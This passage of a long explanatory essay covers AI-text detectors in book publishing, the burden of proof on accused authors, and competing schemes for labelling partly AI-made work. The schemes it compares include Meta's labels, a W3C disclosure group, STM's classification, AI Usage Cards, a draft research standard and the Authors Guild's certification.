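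Friedman goes a little too far, because if drafts can count against an author, they should sometimes count in her favour. Their value depends on the accusation. Early drafts can't rule out that a chatbot polished the last one, but they can show where a particular sentence came from. If Pangram flags a paragraph that appears in nearly the same words in a notebook from before chatbots existed, the detector is almost certainly wrong. If the paragraph first appears fully formed in the final draft, an editor can reasonably ask how it was written. O'Keefe's letter doesn't mention such a comparison. She heard about the publisher's concerns at nine in the morning and wrote to colleagues the same day, which was hardly enough time to read 11 drafts of a novel.

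A version history, which some word processors save automatically, also shows whether a chapter was written sentence by sentence or pasted in all at once. Plagiarism Today advises authors to write in software that keeps such a history. A cheater could still retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and many honest writers use programs that save no useful history.

An editor can also interview the author, asking why a character lies in chapter six or which cuts she regrets. Good answers suggest that the author made the decisions that shaped the book. They are weaker evidence that she wrote the prose, since someone who designed every scene and had a chatbot write it could answer equally well. Interviews are therefore better at revealing an AI-generated plot than AI-generated prose, while detectors examine only the prose.

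### Who has to prove it?

In an ordinary contract dispute, whoever alleges a breach has to show that it probably happened. If one manuscript in ten contains AI text, a flag from the detector in the worked example would meet that standard, because 91% of flagged authors would have AI text in their books. If only one in 100 does, a flag would fall just short. Neither calculation accounts for anything else known about the author.

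In practice, authors have to prove their innocence. An agent who has lost confidence can withdraw a book without proving anything, and a publisher that hasn't signed a contract can stop answering. Falade has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the novel, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), but he had no hearing at which to present them. The book was not due out until 2028, so a proper investigation would not have delayed it.

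The outcome also depends on who decides. A story by Jamir Nazir that won a 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize scored 100% on Pangram. The prize's organisers and the magazine *Granta*, which published the story, stood by it and pointed out that detectors are imperfect. By contrast, Mertens lost her agent and her existing deals over a Pangram result.

In its article on detectors, the Authors Guild tells publishers never to rely on the tools alone, to disclose their methods, to keep up with changes in accuracy, and to give authors a full opportunity to respond. It says a publisher commits a serious breach if it cancels a contract solely because of a detector score or an accusation, though the Guild represents authors and a court might disagree. In autumn 2026, the Guild issued separate guidance on detectors and undisclosed AI use, *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, in which it responds to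 authors' fear of false accusations and also asks authors to be transparent about their AI use.

Agents disagree about what they owe their clients. According to Friedman, some were angry that O'Keefe had not defended her client. O'Keefe maintained that she could not represent work that AI had generated or enhanced. Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, told Publishers Weekly that everyone involved should be open about how they use the tools. The literary scout Kelly Farber calls for collective action in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*. A shared procedure would at least have helped Mertens, because O'Keefe could have used the same detector as the publishers before she submitted the novel and discussed the result with her client privately, with no deals at stake.

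Agents and publishers could also use milder penalties. Journals can correct a published paper instead of retracting it, and an unpublished novel is much easier to correct. A publisher that finds a few AI paragraphs could ask the author to rewrite them. Losing an agent and every foreign deal is a severe punishment for using AI to polish a chapter, though a rewrite would not be enough if the author lied about using AI to write half the book.

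Courts have not yet clarified any of this. Friedman noted in late November that nobody seemed to be suing the agents, publishers or detector companies, many months after the first cases made headlines. Lawsuits are expensive, and an author who sued would have to hand over private documents and messages. Until someone sues, publishers can't be sure how much AI text it takes to break the warranty, or how far a judge would trust a detector.

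### When someone else added the AI text

If Ballard's account is true, she may have broken her warranty without knowing it. The usual warranty is a promise about the text, so it can be false even if the author was honest. Hachette dealt with Ballard and had no contract with her editor, so she is the obvious person to answer to the publisher. She could then try to recover her losses from the editor, and would have a much better chance if their agreement had banned AI.

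The duty to disclose is different, because nobody can disclose what she doesn't know. An author who hires an editor should ask whether the editor uses AI and keep the file she sent. If Ballard still has hers, comparing it with the published book might show which sentences the editor added, so it would be far more useful than early drafts. Hachette could reasonably refuse to sell a book containing AI text whatever the comparison showed, but it would have no reason to treat her as dishonest if her own version contained none.

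When the publisher hires the editor, the publisher should be responsible for the edits. The Guild's model clauses include a promise by the publisher not to use AI for substantial editing, though it may use AI to check spelling and grammar. Without such a promise, a publisher's editor could add AI text to a book whose author has guaranteed that it contains none.

The clauses also require written permission before a publisher puts a manuscript into a public chatbot to produce summaries, assessments or marketing copy. Publishers can reject all of these terms, and a first-time author has little power to insist on them. It is unclear whether running a manuscript through a detector, which Falade says he never agreed to, would count as an assessment under this clause.

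Some publishers disclose their own AI use, but in general terms. Penguin Random House has said that it uses AI detection. Hachette tells authors on its website that it uses AI for "operational" tasks, such as generating short marketing text, and not for "creative" ones, but admits that the difference can be hard to define. Many authors would call writing marketing text for their book creative work, and a general statement doesn't show them whether AI wrote the advertisement for their own novel. Hachette asks its authors to disclose any use of AI in the writing process, so it could reasonably tell each of them how it used AI on their book.

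## How should work that is partly human and partly AI be labelled?

Some of the disputed novels may be human work with some AI in it, but a publisher has to accept or refuse the whole book. A label with only two values, AI or not AI, forces a similar all-or-nothing choice on every picture and article. Meta tried such a label in 2024 and changed the wording after about two months.

### Meta's label for photographs

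In May 2024, Meta began labelling pictures on its platforms "Made with AI" when its software detected the signals that AI tools write into files. Photographers soon found the label on photographs they had taken themselves. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests by the photography site PetaPixel in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. The signal was accurate, since AI had replaced the speck, but many viewers would take "Made with AI" to mean that AI had generated the whole picture.

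On 1 July, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes Meta's admission that the labels "weren’t always aligned with people’s expectations". Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, explains that the new label covers content that people made or edited with AI tools. The new wording was less misleading mainly because it was vaguer. At first, people who clicked on "AI info" still saw the old message, according to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*. Meta later added an explanation that AI might have generated the whole picture or only edited it.

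That September, Meta moved the label for pictures that AI had only edited into the post's menu, where few people would look. Its help page still treats AI-created and AI-modified posts separately. Meta labels advertisements made with its own tools if AI created or materially edited the image, but not if AI only resized it or corrected the colours. The label on these advertisements is usually in a menu, but it appears next to "Sponsored" if the image contains a photorealistic AI-generated person. So the position of Meta's label now roughly grades how much the AI involvement matters, though viewers would have to know the system to understand it.

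By March 2026, Instagram had the opposite problem, leaving most of the AI images in Indicator's test unlabelled. Better label wording does not help when an image has no label.

### Too low or too high

Any binary label needs a threshold. Meta's was originally very low, while Adobe, which makes Photoshop, wants a very high one. Adobe's Andy Parsons told The Verge that platforms should call an image AI-made only when it is "wholly AI generated". That would have protected the photographers, but it would also let someone use AI to add a cheering crowd to a real photograph of a politician without getting a label.

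Much writing also mixes human and AI work. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) summarises a survey of writing professionals in which 63% used AI to generate text that they then edited, and only 7% used it to generate text for publication. These are shares of writers, not articles, but they suggest that how much writing gets labelled would depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

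Suppose a magazine publishes 100 features a year. Twenty involve no AI, 60 involve only a grammar tool, 15 contain passages that a chatbot drafted, and five were mostly written by a chatbot. A label for any AI use would go on 80 features, including the 60 that used only a grammar tool. Readers would soon stop noticing it, and the five mostly written by a chatbot would be hard to pick out. A label only for mostly generated features would go on those five and leave the 15 mixed ones looking the same as the 20 that involved no AI.

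An intermediate threshold that labelled 20 features would suit most readers better. But the tram feature, with its two AI-drafted paragraphs, would carry the same label as an article written almost entirely by a chatbot. A reader who objects to all generative AI would also still be buying 60 unlabelled features that she might have refused.

### Four questions in one word

The label "AI" combines four separate questions: how much of the final text AI wrote, which task it did, how carefully a person reviewed its work, and how much its contribution matters to the work's value. The answers to the four questions differ in these invented cases.

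| Case | AI's share of the text | Task | Human review | Importance to the work's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel with a chatbot's plot twist | None | Ideas | Thorough | High |
| A boiler manual translated by AI | All | Translation | Thorough | Modest |
| A health leaflet with one AI-supplied dose | One number | Drafting | None | Very high |
| A cookbook with an AI-made index | A few pages | Indexing | Light | Low |

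A label based on percentages would rank the boiler manual as the most AI-made of the four and the novel as not AI-made at all, though readers of detective stories would probably disagree about the novel. The leaflet, which is the only one of the four that could kill someone, would score close to zero.

The same task can also matter more in one field than in another. At the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May 2026, Seghers, Weaver and Perkins (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, asked participants to move around the room to show whether a chemical engineer should disclose using AI to polish a paper's language. Then they asked the same about a philosopher. Their slides give the argument for treating the two differently, which is that a philosopher's exact wording is part of the argument, so even polishing can change it. (ChatGPT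 supplied the arguments for and against, as the slides disclose.)

Percentages are hard to interpret even for a single task. In Vancouver, Seghers and colleagues showed one published statement that AI had optimised less than 10% of the code and handled the "proofreading and editing of 25% of manuscript". The editing figure could mean that AI moved some commas in a quarter of the paragraphs or that it rewrote every sentence in them. The 5% limit in the Authors Guild's model clause is clearer because it counts generated text, but it wouldn't cover a plot twist suggested by AI.

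### What the graded schemes record

A graded label states how much AI did, or which tasks it did. Several groups have proposed one, and they grade quite different things.

The simplest is for web pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, hosts a volunteer group that wants publishers to put a disclosure in a page's code. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* shows that someone proposed the group in February 2026 and that it first met in May, partly to help websites comply with the EU's Article 50. W3C has not endorsed its work. Search Engine Journal lists the proposed values:

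- "none", for no AI involvement
- "ai-assisted", for human writing that AI edited or refined
- "ai-generated", for AI writing with human prompting, review or both
- "autonomous", for AI writing without human oversight
- "mixed", for a page whose sections differ

A website can label a single section or picture, which suits mixed work. But the label "ai-generated" covers both a draft that an expert spent a week checking and one that somebody requested and never read. The scheme also doesn't clearly cover human writing based on a chatbot's idea. A web developer who writes at shkspr.mobi wonders whether a photograph counts if the camera enhanced it. He or she has also seen little public progress from the group behind the scheme.

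*ai_disclosure*, a proposed add-on for the web-publishing system Drupal, records one of nine grades of AI involvement, with separate grades for translation and summaries. It then calculates whether EU law requires a label. Keeping these steps separate is a good idea because a magazine could record the facts once, then apply different countries' rules or its own stricter rule.

Schemes for researchers mostly sort AI use by task. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the trade association for scholarly publishers, lists nine activities:

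- improving the language
- drafting text
- translating
- making illustrations
- making charts of real data
- tidying data
- tidying code
- finding references
- presenting AI output as if it were real research data

STM's earlier guidelines recommend banning the last of these activities and not requiring disclosure of the first, improving the language. Each publisher decides what authors may do with the rest and whom they must tell. The boundary between improving the language and drafting is still awkward, because an author who has AI "significantly" rewrite her text has moved from one to the other.

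*AI Usage Cards* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a card that is closer to a form than a label. The University of Göttingen's *What Are AI Usage Cards?* describes four sections, covering the project and its tools, the research methods, the writing and presentation, and the ethics and limitations. Authors explain what AI did, how they checked it and what could still be wrong. A card gives no overall grade, so it can describe an unusual case well, but readers can't compare two papers at a glance.

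The most ambitious scheme is the shared research standard on which the International Science Council and others are consulting. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors disclose AI use if it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, an author asks whether a colleague in the same field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand the research or judge its reliability. Resnik and Hosseini's test for substantial use lists kinds of task, whereas this one depends on what readers in the field need to know, so a philosopher and an engineer can correctly reach different answers about whether to disclose using AI to polish their writing.

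The proposal is also useful because it requires authors to consider the combined effect of many small uses and doesn't let them avoid disclosure just because a person later checked a decision they had left to AI. The organisers rejected a percentage threshold because they knew of no single clear way to calculate AI's share of a piece of research.

AI uses above the threshold fall into 18 categories, from idea generation to editing. This consultation round closed on 16 October, according to SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research* (2026). Weaver, Seghers and colleagues expect to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" in a third round between late 2026 and early 2027.

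| Scheme | What it sorts | Does it cover ideas? | Does it cover human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C group | Sections of a web page, by five values | No | Barely |
| STM | Manuscript preparation, by nine activities | No | No |
| AI Usage Cards | A whole project, in four sections | Yes | Yes, in the author's words |
| Draft research standard | Research and writing, by 18 tasks | Yes | Still under consultation |

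Schemes for authors outside universities are looser. The Authors Guild added a "Categories of Use" section to its guide in May 2026. The Guild treats AI use as a spectrum, on which generating a book's metadata raises fewer concerns than generating a chapter. It also discusses background uses, such as research, bouncing ideas off a chatbot or fine-tuning a model on one's own books. An earlier edition was unusually strict about ideas, as the Guild wanted authors to tell readers if they had followed a detailed AI outline of the plot, setting and characters, even if they wrote the prose themselves.

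Mediabistro describes guidelines for ghostwriters that divide AI use into three tiers. The first covers administrative uses such as transcribing interviews, the second covers research and brainstorming, and the third covers generating material. Ghostwriters should tell clients about even first-tier uses, including spell checking. Such detail would be absurd on a book jacket, but a client who has hired someone to write in her name may have good reasons to ask for it.

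### Declaring AI text, or certifying that there is none

The US Copyright Office requires people registering a work to declare any AI-generated content that is more than minimal and to exclude it from their claim. If the magazine registered the tram feature, it would have to exclude the two paragraphs, though perhaps not the freelancer's own changes to them. It wouldn't have to mention that her angle came from a chatbot, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The rule works well for deciding what an author owns, but readers can learn little from it about who did the thinking.

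An author can also label a book as human-written. The Authors Guild introduced a mark for this in early 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out 'Human Authored' Certification Program* (2025). Authors certify their own books. The scheme has since opened to non-members, who pay $10 a title, and the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification* limits it to books published in the United States.

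It is also hard to decide how much AI use should disqualify a book from the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark. The Guild originally let authors use AI for research, brainstorming and outlining without losing the mark. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called these exceptions "a little disappointing". The Guild has since removed the exceptions for brainstorming and outlining. Its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explains that a detailed AI outline could replace human creativity. But the definition still refers only to the text, so a novelist who took her plot from a chatbot and wrote every word herself seems to meet its wording but not its intent.

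For editing, the Authors Guild permits AI tools that correct individual words, but not ones that rewrite full sentences. A novelist with limited English who had AI rewrite her sentences to make them smoother could not use the Guild's mark, even though the plot, characters and first draft were hers.

### The tram feature under five rules

The table applies four of the schemes and the EU's rule for published text to the freelancer's three uses of AI. It treats the research schemes as if they covered journalism, and the Human Authored mark as if it covered articles.

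| Rule | Summary and list of studies | Two drafted paragraphs | Grammar tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C group's values | No suitable value | "ai-generated" | "ai-assisted", for the rest of the text |
| STM's classification | "Gathering references", if she cites the studies | Drafting | Improving language; no disclosure needed |
| Draft research standard | Disclose if they shaped her conclusions | Disclose | No disclosure needed |
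| Human Authored mark | Allowed as research | Article can't carry the mark | Allowed, if it changed only words |
| EU rule for text | No label | No label, because the editor reviewed them and the magazine is responsible | No label |

The same two paragraphs count as AI-generated under one rule, are disqualifying under another and need no label under a third. Each result is consistent with the purpose of its rule. The EU rule is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for the text, the Guild's rule is meant to establish who chose the words, and the research standard is based on what a colleague would need to know.

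Only the draft standard clearly covers whether the chatbot's research shaped the article, and that research may well have been the chatbot's biggest contribution. Under the Human Authored rules, the freelancer could qualify for the mark by rewriting the tram history from scratch. The angle would still have come from the chatbot, but the commuter would see a mark suggesting that it came from the freelancer.

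The commuter would also not see the W3C values unless her browser or the website displayed them. The whole page would be labelled "mixed", as many pages might soon be. The advantage of the W3C system is that each part of a page can have its own value. The magazine could mark its illustration "ai-generated", and the news app could mark its summary "autonomous" if nobody there had read it.

### Can people fill in a detailed label?

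*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) tested a form that turns a researcher's answers into a disclosure statement. The researcher rates AI's help as none, low, medium or high for each of six activities, including brainstorming, coding, drafting and language editing. Thirty-one academics each chose a paper they had worked on, wrote a disclosure without help, and then used the form.

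The team scored each statement on whether it gave six details: the tool, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, what for, how much, and who was responsible. Statements written without help contained 1.9 of the six on average, and those written with the form contained 4.4. Four of the 31 people stated the extent of AI use when they wrote on their own, compared with 23 when they used the form. One unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits. The version written with the form added that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and made or revised several figures.

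Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the form asks for the details the team counted, and everyone used it second, after they had thought about the task. But the participants had read a definition with instructions to state where they used AI and who was responsible, and only five did each without the form. A form seems to work better than instructions, as medical journals' submission forms also suggest. The study can't show that the longer statements were more accurate, since nobody compared them with what their authors had done.

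Even honest authors may not remember which parts of a work were theirs. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people developed ideas and wrote alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence had been theirs, most often after mixed work. The freelancer should therefore fill in her form on the day she files, or keep notes as she works.

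People also disagree about how much credit a contribution deserves. In a survey of knowledge workers, Jessica He and colleagues at IBM found that the credit people gave AI depended on what it had contributed, how much, and who had taken the initiative. They gave AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. If people judge their own work the same way, a writer might rate a chatbot's help as "low" and the same help from a colleague as "medium", without meaning to deceive anyone. One academic in the DAISY study worried about the opposite mistake, that reviewers would read too much into a word such as "few". A label that names the task and the passage, such as "drafted the two paragraphs on the old network", avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a rating.

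Software might eventually check the ratings. EditLens, a detector from the company behind Pangram, is trained on human texts and AI-edited versions of them, and estimates how much the AI changed the original. If an author declared only grammar help but a whole chapter scored as heavily edited, an editor would have a reason to ask about it. But detectors analyse only the wording, and they seem to agree least on mixed texts. Russell and colleagues found this with newspaper articles.

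### Is the detail worth the trouble?

Detailed labels take time to fill in, and only honest people will do it. The DAISY team estimates that its form takes five to ten minutes, and the questionnaire for an AI Usage Card takes about five, according to a poster by Wahle and colleagues. That seems reasonable for a research paper that took a year, but not for a 200-word news item. Some authors write far more than any rule requires. One statement shown in Vancouver gives the dates of two ChatGPT sessions, describes the slides the author uploaded, and explains how the author chose new labels for a figure. Participants there asked how long disclosures would get. A threshold like the draft standard's would keep most of this manageable, since someone who used AI only to correct grammar would have nothing to fill in.

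Describing the human review can take longer than describing the AI. Weaver and colleagues give examples ranging from one sentence saying the authors reviewed everything to a full account of who reran each analysis and checked each source. The single sentence is nearly worthless, as the 95 papers with an identical disclosure showed. The full account is useful to a referee, but for most magazine articles, naming the person who checked the facts would be enough.

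Another objection is that nobody can verify disclosures. A machine-learning lecturer who helped to design DAISY said that disclosure depends purely on authors' willingness, "because there is no proof in any sense". Another participant worried that authors could admit to grammar help to hide something bigger. Both are right, but a detailed statement is at least easier to prove false than a vague one. Almost nothing could contradict the freelancer if she writes that AI assisted with her article, but her notes, an earlier draft or a colleague might if she writes that a chatbot drafted two paragraphs and nothing else. Silence is harder still to contradict. According to the consultation document, a paper with no disclosure may mean that its authors used no AI, thought their use too minor, never considered the question or decided to hide it. The consultation's organisers are considering a compulsory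 statement for everyone, including those with nothing to declare.

Readers may also ignore the details. There is little evidence on this, because the DAISY study tested writers, not readers. The longer note in Prajod and colleagues' small newsroom experiment did affect trust, so at least some people must have read it. But a commuter reading an article about trams won't work through 18 categories. The freelancer could give her editor the full form, and the magazine could print one sentence at the foot of the article with a link to the rest.

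That sentence might read: "A chatbot suggested studies for this article and drafted the section on the old tram network, which our editor checked." It names the tasks and the reviewer, needs no percentage, and fits under a headline on a phone. A completely honest label would also include the fact that the freelancer read only some of the studies, though she might prefer to read the rest before publication.
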